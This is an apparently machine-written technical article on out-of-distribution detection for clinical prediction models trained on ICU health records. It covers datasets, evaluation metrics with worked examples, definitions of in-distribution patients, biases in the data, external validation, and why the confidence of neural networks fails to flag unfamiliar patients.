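# Out-of-distribution detection in electronic health records

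## Hospital records and the task of an out-of-distribution detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in electronic health records is the task of recognising patients who do not resemble those in a clinical prediction model's training data, ideally before a clinician acts on the model's output. An electronic health record (EHR) is the data a hospital stores about a patient's care. Its structured part consists of laboratory values, vital signs, codes, orders and their timestamps, and excludes free-text notes and images. Prediction models use this structured data to estimate a risk, such as the risk of dying in hospital. They return a number for any input of the right length, so a model trained on adults can still produce a score for a newborn.

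### What reaches the model

Suppose a 71-year-old man enters an intensive care unit (ICU) with pneumonia, and after 48 hours a model estimates his chance of dying in hospital. By then the nurses have charted his heart rate about fifty times. The laboratory has measured his blood pH four times, all on the first day. His record also contains some drug orders, a few codes from an earlier admission, and many empty fields.

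Researchers can study records like his because several hospitals have released theirs, with identifying details removed. Three databases recur in this literature:

- MIMIC comes from a single hospital in Boston. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe a version with 73,181 ICU stays between 2008 and 2019, and *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data with language models, puts the current release at about 94,000.
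- eICU pools 200,859 stays from 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*.
- AmsterdamUMCdb comes from one Dutch academic centre. The original release held 23,106 admissions from 2003 to 2016, and DANS's *How to reuse data* (2026), a presentation from the Dutch research data archive's open day, announces a staged successor with 78,000 admissions up to 2023.

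Diagnosis codes and empty fields in such data need careful interpretation. Johnson and colleagues explain that in MIMIC-IV, trained staff read the signed notes and then assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per hospital encounter for billing. The codes for the pneumonia patient's current stay may therefore not exist yet when a model runs on his second day. An empty field is even harder to interpret. It can mean that nobody thought a test was necessary, which is information about the patient, or just that the hospital's software never passes the item on. Only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any entries in the drug infusion table, and Pollard and colleagues report that many left the microbiology table empty because staff had to fill it in by hand.

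Most prediction models need a table row with the same columns for every patient, so they cannot use fifty heart rates and four pH values directly. In *Trust Issues*, one of the first comparisons of OOD detection methods on hospital tables, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used 14 clinical variables present in both MIMIC-III (the predecessor of MIMIC-IV) and eICU, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, glucose and pH. They divided the first 48 hours into seven overlapping windows: the whole period, its first and last 10%, its first and last 25%, and its two halves. For each variable in each window, they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements, which gave 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 columns. They then rescaled each column by its mean and standard deviation and filled missing values with the column's mean.

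For the man with pneumonia, the last 10% of the period is a little under five hours and contains no pH measurement. The recipe fills in the missing values with the mean, which becomes zero after rescaling, so that part of his row looks like an average patient's. The number of measurements is the only value that still shows his pH wasn't measured, provided the software stores it as a zero before rescaling.

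Other groups prepare the record differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) uses Amsterdam data in 24-hour windows, with one row for each day of a stay, so 15,753 patients produced 58,142 rows. It keeps 56 of the 5,269 columns, of which 49 are continuous and 7 are categorical. Tables that combine the two are known as mixed-type data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), a benchmark of 24 detection methods, reuses the six statistics but chooses variables that hospitals record for most patients. It also excludes any patient whose row still has a missing value, so its records are more complete than those a ward produces.

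These choices matter because a detector's score for a patient depends only on the row. The 588 columns contain no diagnosis codes, so a disease that no training patient had is detectable only through its effect on vital signs and blood values. In one of the Amsterdam experiments, no column recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator, so the detectors had to detect this from the other columns.

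### A score and a threshold

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give the usual formal definition. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a patient's row and y the outcome, here death or survival. A detector is a function f that turns any row into a single number, the novelty score, together with a threshold λ:

- if f(x) ≥ λ, the detector flags the patient as OOD;
- if f(x) < λ, it treats the patient as in-distribution (ID), meaning a member of the population that the training data represent.

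A good f gives low scores to ID patients and high scores to OOD patients. It can't use the patient's outcome, because nobody knows yet whether he will survive. The threshold λ is chosen separately. A higher λ causes fewer false alarms on ID patients but misses more OOD patients.

The definition does not specify how to compute f, and the methods fall into three families. Post-hoc detectors use the outputs or inner layers of an existing prediction model. The simplest of them treat a row as possibly novel when the model's highest predicted probability is low. Density-based detectors learn from the inputs alone and score how improbable a row is, or how poorly it can be reconstructed from a compressed copy. Distance-based detectors score how far a row, or its representation inside the prediction model, lies from the training data. The families overlap because a detector that measures distance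 in an inner layer of a trained model is also post-hoc.

### Measuring a detector on ten patients

To test a detector, researchers need patients whose group they already know. They score some ID patients held back from training and some patients from a group they have declared OOD, and then check how well the scores separate the two. Suppose that a detector gives ten patients these scores:

| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
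|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random OOD patient scores higher than a random ID patient. Six ID and four OOD patients make 24 pairs. The OOD patient with score 5 scores higher than four of the ID patients, the one with score 7 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. The OOD patient therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score ID patients higher than OOD patients.

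AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a hospital needs one to decide which patients to flag. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95% detection) is the share of ID patients flagged when λ is just low enough to catch 95% of the OOD patients. With four OOD patients, this means catching all of them, so λ has to be 5. The detector then also flags two of the six ID patients, those with scores 6 and 8, so FPR@95 is 33%.

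A detector can have a reasonable AUROC but a very high FPR@95. If the OOD patient with score 5 scored 0 instead, AUROC would drop to 17 out of 24, or 0.71, which still looks usable. But to catch that patient, λ would have to fall to 0, and the detector would flag everybody. The two measures also diverge in real detectors, though less drastically. In one test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, two methods with AUROCs of about 0.80 had FPR@95 values of 60% and 82%, though both figures varied widely between runs.

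Neither measure depends on how rare OOD patients are, but their rarity matters a great deal in practice. If ten of a thousand admissions are OOD and a detector has an FPR@95 of 33%, clinicians using that threshold would see about 330 false alarms and nine or ten true ones.

The same papers also use AUROC to measure how well the prediction model's risk score separates patients who die from patients who survive. The neural networks that Ulmer and colleagues trained reached about 0.85 on that task. This AUROC does not measure whether the model, or any detector attached to it, can recognise an unfamiliar patient.

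### Four tasks that resemble OOD detection

**Finding data-entry errors.** Suppose a nurse types the pneumonia patient's temperature as 375 instead of 37.5. The row is now far from anything in the training data, but the patient is no more unusual than before, and the remedy is to correct the entry and run the model again. With a truly unfamiliar patient, every value may be correct. Research often doesn't separate the two cases clearly, because a detector's only input is the row and because researchers often create test cases by corrupting data. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one column at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and counted the results as OOD, on the reasonable ground that deployed models do receive corrupted values. A high AUROC on such a test is stronger evidence that a detector will catch typing errors and faulty devices than that it will catch new kinds of patient.

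Some detectors look for unusual care given to a familiar kind of patient. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart surgery patient who has had the blood thinner heparin for six days and whose platelet count is low and still falling. Doctors would normally order a test for a dangerous reaction to heparin. If they have not, the missing order is the anomaly. The score is 1 − P(y | x), where x is the patient's state and y now stands for what the staff did or did not do, so it is high when past patients in the same state rarely received the same management. The work is much older than its 2026 copy, since the model was trained on patients seen before 2005 and tested on later ones. Critical care physicians judged 121 of 222 selected alerts useful, and the share rose from 19% among the lowest scores to 72% among the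 highest. An OOD detector scores only x, so it could miss this case.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags patients for whom the training data offer little support, but the model's predictions for them may still be right. Ulmer and colleagues found that the rows of MIMIC-III and eICU hardly overlap, which makes each an extreme case of OOD data for a model trained on the other, yet mortality prediction carried over well between them. A model can also be wrong about familiar patients. If the training data include thousands of elderly patients with pneumonia, and about half of those in a particular condition died, a model that gives a similar patient a 50% risk of death will often predict the wrong outcome. Some researchers would link novelty more closely to error. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* argues that the novelty score should draw on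 what the fitted model has learned about which variables matter for its prediction, so a strange value in a column the model ignores should count for little.

**Testing whether a whole population has changed.** If a neighbouring hospital closes its ICU, the average age of admissions might rise from 62 to 67 over the next two months. Each new patient may still resemble someone in the training data, so a detector that checks patients one at a time might not flag any of them. A statistical test that compares this month's records with last year's would easily detect the change, but only after enough patients have been admitted. Zadorozhny and colleagues make the same distinction between flagging a patient in real time and finding atypical batches in retrospect.

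The field's formal definitions tend to obscure this last difference. Ulmer and colleagues call a data point OOD if it comes from a distribution q(x) that differs from the training distribution p(x), which they call covariate shift. (Other authors reserve that term for cases where the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same.) Taken literally, the definition makes an 80-year-old OOD as soon as the hospital starts to admit more people like him, even if his row is identical to one from the year before and no function of the row alone could tell the two apart.

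## Who counts as in-distribution in a hospital

An 80-year-old whose row matches one from the year before is hard to classify because "the training distribution" can refer to several things. A patient could count as in-distribution because their row resembles those in the training sample, because they meet the rules researchers used to select that sample, because they fit the purpose the model was built for, or because the model predicts well for them. These four tests often disagree.

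Many OOD methods come from research on images, but that research doesn't establish which patients count as in-distribution. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, most work treats an input as OOD when its true label is not among the classes the model can output. A photograph of a horse would be OOD for a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog". A mortality model can output both possible outcomes, survival and death, so no patient would be OOD under this definition, and Ulmer and colleagues set it aside.

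### Four definitions

When doctors consider moving an adult out of the ICU, a model like the one in the Amsterdam study by Zadorozhny and colleagues estimates the chance that the patient will die or return within seven days. Each row of its training data describes the last day of one ICU stay.

A patient is usually considered in-distribution (ID) if their row could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the training rows. This definition has no natural boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. Nothing in those results shows at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution. The researchers also cite evidence that in data with many dimensions, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images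 span. Strictly speaking, only the training data are certain to be ID, and a hospital row with 588 columns raises the same problem.

A study's inclusion and exclusion criteria give a sharper definition, under which a patient who meets them is ID. Ulmer and colleagues kept patients aged 18 or over who spent at least 48 hours in the ICU, had some data from those hours and did not move between ICUs during the admission. These filters reduced MIMIC-III from 61,532 ICU stays to 21,139. By this definition, about two thirds of the stays are OOD, including those of adults who recovered or died within two days. Some of the criteria have more to do with keeping the dataset clean than with which patients doctors want to treat, and *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that a badly defined cohort gives performance estimates that do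 not hold in clinical practice.

One way to define who is in-distribution (ID) is by the model's intended use in the clinic. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that developers should state when a model will make predictions, for whom and for what purpose, and then test it on exactly those people. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If a hospital in Manchester uses it first and a hospital in London adopts it later, the model stays the same but its target population changes. Londoners with chest pain become ID because of a management decision, which no detector could infer from the patient data.

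Guérin and colleagues prefer to define a model's scope by accuracy, as the set of inputs it answers correctly. They want a monitor to reject all other inputs, even those that look familiar. Their experiments used image classifiers, whose answers are right or wrong. If a clinical model gives a patient a 20% risk of death and the patient survives, the prediction was neither right nor wrong. Checking it requires a group of such patients, to see whether about 20 in 100 die. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge a group version of their definition, in which a set of inputs is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level, but they note that this version does not apply to single inputs.

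Some authors combine definitions. The 2021 survey also offers a wording under which OOD samples are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which covers both accuracy and intended use. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) joins accuracy to resemblance mathematically. It derives the best rule for refusing to predict under several ways of weighing the costs, and each time the rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold:

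r(x) + μ · p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

Here r(x) is the expected error for an ID patient with row x, the fraction measures how much more common that row is among OOD patients than among ID patients, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The rule would refuse to predict for both an unfamiliar patient and a familiar one whose outcome has a probability close to 50%. It is hard to use in practice because it depends on p_OOD, the distribution of future unfamiliar patients, which a hospital rarely knows.

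### Five patients

The table applies the four definitions to the ICU discharge model.

| Patient | Resembles the training rows? | Eligible? | Intended? | Model accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Adult with a new infectious disease | Depends on the blood values | Yes | Undecided | Unknown at first |
| Eligible adult with a rare disease | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Too few cases to tell |
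| Adult five days before leaving the ICU | Partly | Not yet | Not yet | No outcome to check yet |
| Known patient after the laboratory changes an assay | Usually | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model's use of that test |

Of the patient groups that Ulmer and colleagues withheld from training, newborns differed from the training set in the largest share of columns and were the only group that the detectors could separate from it. Even for newborns, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the group is in-distribution. If nearly all of a group of newborns go home safely, a model that gives each of them a low risk will look accurate without having learned anything about newborns.

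Patients with a new infectious disease are harder to classify. Eligibility criteria from 2018 do not mention COVID-19, so an adult recovering from it in 2020 satisfies all of them, and his doctors want a risk score for him as much as for any other patient. His blood values may look like those of patients with other viral pneumonias. Zadorozhny and colleagues counted 130 confirmed and 140 suspected COVID-19 patients as OOD because the disease was new. That is reasonable for a test, but some of the suspected patients may have had a type of pneumonia already in the training data.

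A changed assay alters the measurement but not the patient. Suppose the laboratory replaces its test for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, with one that reads 10% higher. The Amsterdam data have columns for creatinine and for the ratio of urea to creatinine, so creatinine rises by 10% and the ratio falls by about 9%. Both may stay well within the usual range, and a detector that looks at one patient at a time will probably find nothing odd. The prediction model's risk estimates still change for every patient whose creatinine it uses. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) includes changes in measurement procedures among its reasons for expecting performance to vary between hospitals and over time.

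### Static and dynamic criteria

A patient can be in-distribution on one day of a hospital stay and out-of-distribution on another, so the label applies to a patient on a particular day. Zadorozhny and colleagues call criteria such as age static because they hold for the whole stay. Dynamic criteria depend on something that can change from day to day, such as a treatment or the time left in the ICU. For example, a model restricted to unventilated patients excludes a man with pneumonia on Monday, when he is on a ventilator, and includes him on Thursday, when he is breathing unaided.

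The choice of criterion can change whether a patient counts as ID, even within one study. When the Amsterdam researchers tested detection by time to discharge, they treated 15,695 last-day rows as ID and rows from earlier days as OOD. To test detection of ventilated patients, they treated all 40,923 eligible rows as ID, regardless of the day. The same row from an eligible patient who is not on a ventilator and is five days from discharge is therefore OOD in the first test and ID in the second.

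Static criteria rarely need a detector. If a model is for adults, one line of code can check the age field. Dynamic criteria are harder to enforce because some of them become known only afterwards, such as whether today is a patient's last day in the ICU. The Amsterdam team chose last-day rows because doctors should use the model when they are already considering discharge, but the data doesn't record what doctors are considering. If someone uses the model three days early, a detector might flag the patient based on blood values and vital signs. Most of the Amsterdam detectors did give higher scores to patients further from discharge.

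A study that requires complete records will over-represent sick patients, an effect that is easy to overlook. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill (class 4 on the standard scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Healthy patients with few blood tests may therefore be excluded from such a study.

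Stricter selection does not always improve a patient group. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared an automatically selected group of pneumonia patients with a carefully reviewed one. Errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the automatically selected group's mortality. A narrower selection brought the results closer to the reviewed data, but they warned that a much narrower group might have hard-to-estimate biases of its own.

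### The record also describes the staff

Sick patients have fuller records because doctors order more tests for them. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well such decisions predict survival. Their data covered 272 types of laboratory test and 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random and predicted whether the patient was alive three years after that year ended. All the models used age, sex and race. One set added the test result. Another added the hour and day of the week of the order, and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one.

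Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests common at routine check-ups. The test's result, its circumstances, or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the circumstances did better than the result for 118 of these, or 68%.

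Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of a test reflects their judgement of the patient. Among patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for abnormally low counts and 91.4% for abnormally high ones.

These associations come from deliberately simple models, and they do not imply that the results would matter less in a model with many other variables. The difference between inpatients and outpatients also explained part of the effect of the hour, so the effect may well be smaller inside a single ICU. The mechanism is not in doubt. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a later study of cancer patients, lists the same two sources of bias: staff test sicker patients more often,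 and they often order a test because they already suspect something.

For a detector, p(x) describes both the patient and the hospital's habits. Of the 588 columns that Ulmer and colleagues built, 98 count measurements. If a hospital starts checking glucose twice as often, seven of these columns change even if its patients do not. The Amsterdam rows include a column for whether staff measured troponin, a sign of heart damage, in the last 24 hours. If the hospital began to test everybody, the rows of patients with healthy hearts would resemble those of past patients whose doctors had suspected a heart attack. Such rows are common in the training data, so a detector would classify them as in-distribution, but a prediction model that had learned to associate the test with higher risk would overestimate the risk of the healthy-hearted patients.

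### Rare patients and minority patients

An eligible adult with a rare disease has few close neighbours in the training data, but the model is meant for him. The same applies on a larger scale to patients with the outcome that the model predicts. In the Amsterdam data, only 4.9% of patients died or were readmitted, roughly 770 of the 15,695. If their rows differ from the others, the density of the training data is a mixture:

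p(x) = 0.951 · p₀(x) + 0.049 · p₁(x)

where p₀ describes the patients who did well and p₁ those who did not. Suppose that both groups are equally compact and barely overlap. A patient at the centre of the small group then has a density about 19 times lower than a patient at the centre of the large one, purely because the group is small. A detector whose novelty score is −log p(x) gives the first patient about 3 points more. With a single column, a patient in the large group would have to lie 2.4 standard deviations from the average to get the same addition.

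Group size has less effect as columns are added, because the score varies more among typical patients. With 56 independent, normally distributed columns, its standard deviation among them is already about 5.3. The more serious problem is that the detector has few examples of the small group to learn from. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that it can then mistakenly flag new patients from this group, even though they are an essential part of the data, and recommend checking the group's novelty scores separately. Training a separate detector for each outcome would not help, because choosing the right detector would require knowing the outcome first.

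An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among the patients a model is meant to identify. Suppose that a detector flags 100 of 1,000 ID patients, a false alarm rate of 10%, and that 49 of the 1,000 will die or be readmitted. If 25 of those 49 are flagged and the hospital withholds the scores of flagged patients, it gets no score for about half of the patients the model was built to find. The hospital would miss far fewer of them if it responded to a flag by examining the patient more closely.

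Patients from ethnic minorities face a similar risk, and whether someone is in the minority depends on the hospital. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies eICU hospitals with different populations. Compared with the whole database, hospital 443 has younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 has more white patients, and hospital 283 has older patients and more whose ethnicity staff recorded as "other" or unknown. A young African American patient may therefore have many close matches in a model's training data if the data come from hospital 443, but far fewer if they come from hospital 199.

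Ulmer and colleagues created test groups by ethnicity. For example, they withheld Black patients from training and counted a detector as successful if it flagged them afterwards. The detectors failed this test. That is a weakness under the resemblance definition but the correct result under the eligibility definition, because these patients are adults in an ICU whom the model should serve. A low novelty score does not show that the model works equally well for them. Checking this requires comparing predictions with outcomes in each group.

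### An ordinary record from an excluded group

Weak detectors are one explanation for the failure on most of these groups. Another is that the groups closely resemble the in-distribution patients. A 17-year-old is ineligible for a study of adults, but his blood values may be indistinguishable from an 18-year-old's. When two groups overlap this much, even the best possible detector has a low AUROC.

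Suppose a blood value is normally distributed among both in-distribution (ID) patients and an excluded group. After rescaling, the mean is 0 for ID patients and 0.5 for the excluded group, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The two distributions overlap by about 80%. Let A be the value of a random patient from the excluded group and B the value of a random ID patient.

Suppose that the detector's designers know the excluded group has higher values, so they use the value itself as the novelty score. The AUROC is the chance that A is greater than B. The difference A − B is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and therefore

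AUROC = P(A − B > 0) = Φ(0.5 / √2) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

A detector that has seen only ID patients cannot know which way the next group will differ. If it scores the distance from the centre, −2 is as novel as +2, and the AUROC is the chance that |A| is greater than |B|. This happens when A² − B² is positive. Since A² − B² = (A − B)(A + B), both factors must have the same sign. The sum A + B is also normal with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, and it is independent of A − B because A and B are independent and have equal variances. Each factor is positive with probability 0.638 and negative with probability 0.362, so

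AUROC = 0.638² + 0.362² = 0.407 + 0.131 ≈ 0.54

This is barely better than guessing, although the group differs by half a standard deviation. Small differences add up across columns. If ten independent columns all shift by 0.5 standard deviations, the best detector that uses the direction of the shift reaches 0.87, while one that scores only the distance from the centre reaches about 0.64.

The calculation also helps to interpret a check by Ulmer and colleagues, who ran a statistical test on every column to confirm that their groups differed from the training set, and reported the share of columns with a significant difference. Such tests become very sensitive with large samples. If 1,000 excluded patients are compared with 20,000 others, a shift of half a standard deviation is about fifteen times its standard error, so it is certain to be significant. Yet when only one column shifts by that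 much, individual patients from the two groups are still almost impossible to tell apart.

### Measuring how far two populations differ

Medical statisticians came to the same question through external validation, which means testing a prediction model on patients from elsewhere. Researchers often do this before a hospital adopts a model. If the model does worse on the new patients, it may be flawed, or those patients may differ from the ones it was developed on.

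In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed using a membership model to measure how much a new dataset differs from the development data. They pool the two datasets and fit a logistic regression that predicts which one each patient comes from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. If the membership model's AUROC is near 0.5, the datasets are alike, and the validation only tests whether the original result can be reproduced. If the AUROC is higher, the validation tests whether the original model can be transported to different patients.

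They tried this on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins, developed on 1,295 patients in primary care:

| Dataset | AUROC of the membership model | Patients with a clot | AUROC of the clot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 22% | 0.79 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 |

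In real patients, the clot model was not consistently more accurate on datasets that more closely resembled its development data. It ranked patients better in the two less similar datasets, where predicted risks were more spread out, which makes high-risk and low-risk patients easier to separate. In the most similar dataset, the predicted risks were systematically too high.

Later work used such comparisons to adjust the results as well as to describe the data. Sperrin and colleagues recommended membership models to describe the "validation gap" between the patients in a test and the patients a model is meant for. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to separate the effect of a different mix of patients from a real failure of the model to generalise. Such methods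 give more weight to patients who resemble the target population.

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) replace the membership model with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the row from them. They train it on development data only. The worse it rebuilds a new patient's row, the less similar they consider the patient to that data. Hospitals can share the trained network without sharing patient records, whereas every new membership model needs the original data. In a simulation with two variables, logistic regression sometimes gave points far from all the development data higher similarity scores than nearer points, because it can only divide the plane with a straight line. The autoencoder's similarity scores fell smoothly with distance.

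However, an autoencoder trained on one population may miss a modest shift that a membership model would find, because the membership model uses the new dataset to learn how the populations differ. The detector with an AUROC of 0.64 in the calculation above learned the difference this way.

The study's real data come from the Netherlands Heart Registration and cover patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The researchers used the five hospitals with the most patients (10,693 people) and held out one hospital at a time. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the patients from the other four to predict death within 30 days, and used the remaining 20% for internal validation. Overall, 3.3% of patients died. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is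 better.

When hospital 1, 3, 4 or 5 was held out, the model did worse on it than in internal validation. When the researchers gave more weight to patients who resembled the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared for hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that the mix of patients caused most of it. A gap remained for hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% in the other four hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%, so similar patients may have had different outcomes there. Practice also differed, with doctors at hospital 5 inserting the valve through the femoral artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

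The researchers also divided each held-out hospital's patients into an ID-like group and an OOD group, using the 90th percentile of the development patients' dissimilarity scores as the threshold. The Brier score was markedly worse in the OOD group at all five hospitals. Part of this difference could arise without any fault in the model, because the Brier score rises with mortality when deaths are rare. A perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone a 3% risk has an expected score of 0.029, and one that gives everyone a 10% risk has an expected score of 0.09. The AUROC, which is less sensitive to the number of deaths, also differed between the groups.

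The threshold raises the problem of rare patients again, because it is set so that about a tenth of the development patients lie beyond it. That is three times as many as die within 30 days. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear cut-off and that the choice of percentile depends on how strict a hospital wants to be.

How a hospital should handle the OOD group depends on where the model will run. At hospital 4, prediction errors rose gradually with dissimilarity and then sharply in the most dissimilar tenth of patients. If only the four development hospitals use the model, such patients will arrive occasionally, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest flagging them and withholding the prediction. If hospital 4 adopts the model, these patients are a substantial part of the population the model would have to serve, and the researchers advise adapting the model to them.

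## Why a prediction model's confidence does not reveal unfamiliar patients

The autoencoder in the heart-valve study is a second network, which hospitals would have to train and maintain alongside the prediction model. Researchers have tested many ways to avoid this extra work by using the prediction model's own confidence, but most of them failed on hospital tables. These methods assume that low confidence might indicate an unfamiliar patient, so a predicted survival chance of 55% would be more of a warning than one of 97%. In some tests, the most abnormal records even got the lowest novelty scores.

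### Turning confidence into a novelty score

Let p be the probability of death that a two-class model predicts. The simplest measure of confidence is the maximum class probability, max(p, 1 − p), which runs from 0.5 to 1. Detectors use 1 − max(p, 1 − p) as the novelty score. Another common score is the entropy of the prediction:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its highest value, 0.693, when p is 0.5. With two classes, both scores depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank patients in the same order and have the same AUROC.

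A predicted probability of death near 0.5 can mean that about half of the many similar patients in the training data died (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the training data contain no similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). An OOD detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but this probability alone does not separate the two.

An ensemble is meant to separate them. Researchers train K networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their predictions p₁, …, p_K, whose average is p̄. They can then use any of these scores:

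- the standard deviation, √[(1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²];
- the predictive entropy, H(p̄);
- the mutual information, H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k).

Suppose two networks both give one patient a 50% risk of death, while for a second patient one network gives 10% and the other 90%. The average risk is 50% for both patients, so the predictive entropy is 0.693 for both. The standard deviation of the predictions and the mutual information are both 0 for the first patient, but 0.4 and 0.37 for the second. These two measures reflect only disagreement between the networks, not uncertainty that all the networks share.

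Some methods need less computation to produce several predictions. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with one network, switching off a new random selection of its units each time. Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution for every weight in the network and draws new weights for each prediction.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

The problem already appears in a logistic model with one input. Suppose a model predicts death from a blood value x, measured in standard deviations from the average patient:

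p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 2))

| Blood value x | −3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk p | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| Novelty score 1 − max(p, 1 − p) | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

A patient with x = 2 gets the highest novelty score, although the training data probably contain many such patients. Every patient with a value above 4 gets a lower score than the average patient. A value of 10 is almost certainly an error, yet it gets the lowest score in the table.

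Suppose that x is normally distributed and a software fault multiplies it by 10. A corrupted record scores higher than an ordinary one only if its value is closer to 2. Ordinary patients are on average about 2 units away from that point, so the corrupted value has to fall roughly between 0 and 4, and the original value between 0 and 0.4. The chance of this is about 0.16, which is also the AUROC. If the fault multiplies x by 100, the AUROC drops to about 0.02, so the detector gets worse as the error gets larger.

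Neural networks are more flexible than logistic models, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type behaves the same way at a distance. It consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. For a two-class model, the argument concerns the log-odds of death, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal x − 2 in the logistic example. It has four steps:

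1. For any given row, each unit is either on (positive input) or off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network is a weighted sum of the columns plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.
2. A network has a finite number of such patterns, and each one applies in a convex region. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so a line leading away from the data must eventually reach a region that it never leaves.
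3. In that last region, the log-odds change at a constant rate along the line.
4. Unless the rate is zero, the log-odds go to plus or minus infinity and p approaches 1 or 0. The novelty score falls towards its minimum.

A network with two units can illustrate the regions. Let the log-odds be −2 + 3 · max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 3). They rise by 3 per unit of x between 1 and 3, and by 1 per unit above 3. At x = 10 they reach 11, a risk of 99.998%. Below x = 1 both units output zero, so the risk stays at 12% however low x falls. This is the exception in the fourth step. Confidence still doesn't reveal unfamiliar patients here, because an implausibly low value gets the same novelty score as an average patient.

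Hein and colleagues multiplied all the columns of a row by the same growing factor. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a similar result for a single growing column, which is closer to what a typing error or faulty device does to a hospital record. The proof requires every entry of V in the final region to be non-zero, and confidence approaches certainty only if the column also affects the classes differently.

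They extended the argument to ensembles and dropout but reached a weaker conclusion, that the standard uncertainty scores settle at a fixed value far from the data. This value need not be low. Suppose that the predictions of five networks all approach 1 as the value in one column grows. Their standard deviation and mutual information then approach 0, so the record looks very familiar. If three networks approach 1 and two approach 0, the standard deviation approaches 0.49 and the mutual information 0.67, and the ensemble would flag the record. An ensemble therefore flags records far from the data only if its members extrapolate in opposite directions. Networks that have learned from the same patients that fast breathing is dangerous will mostly extrapolate in the same direction.

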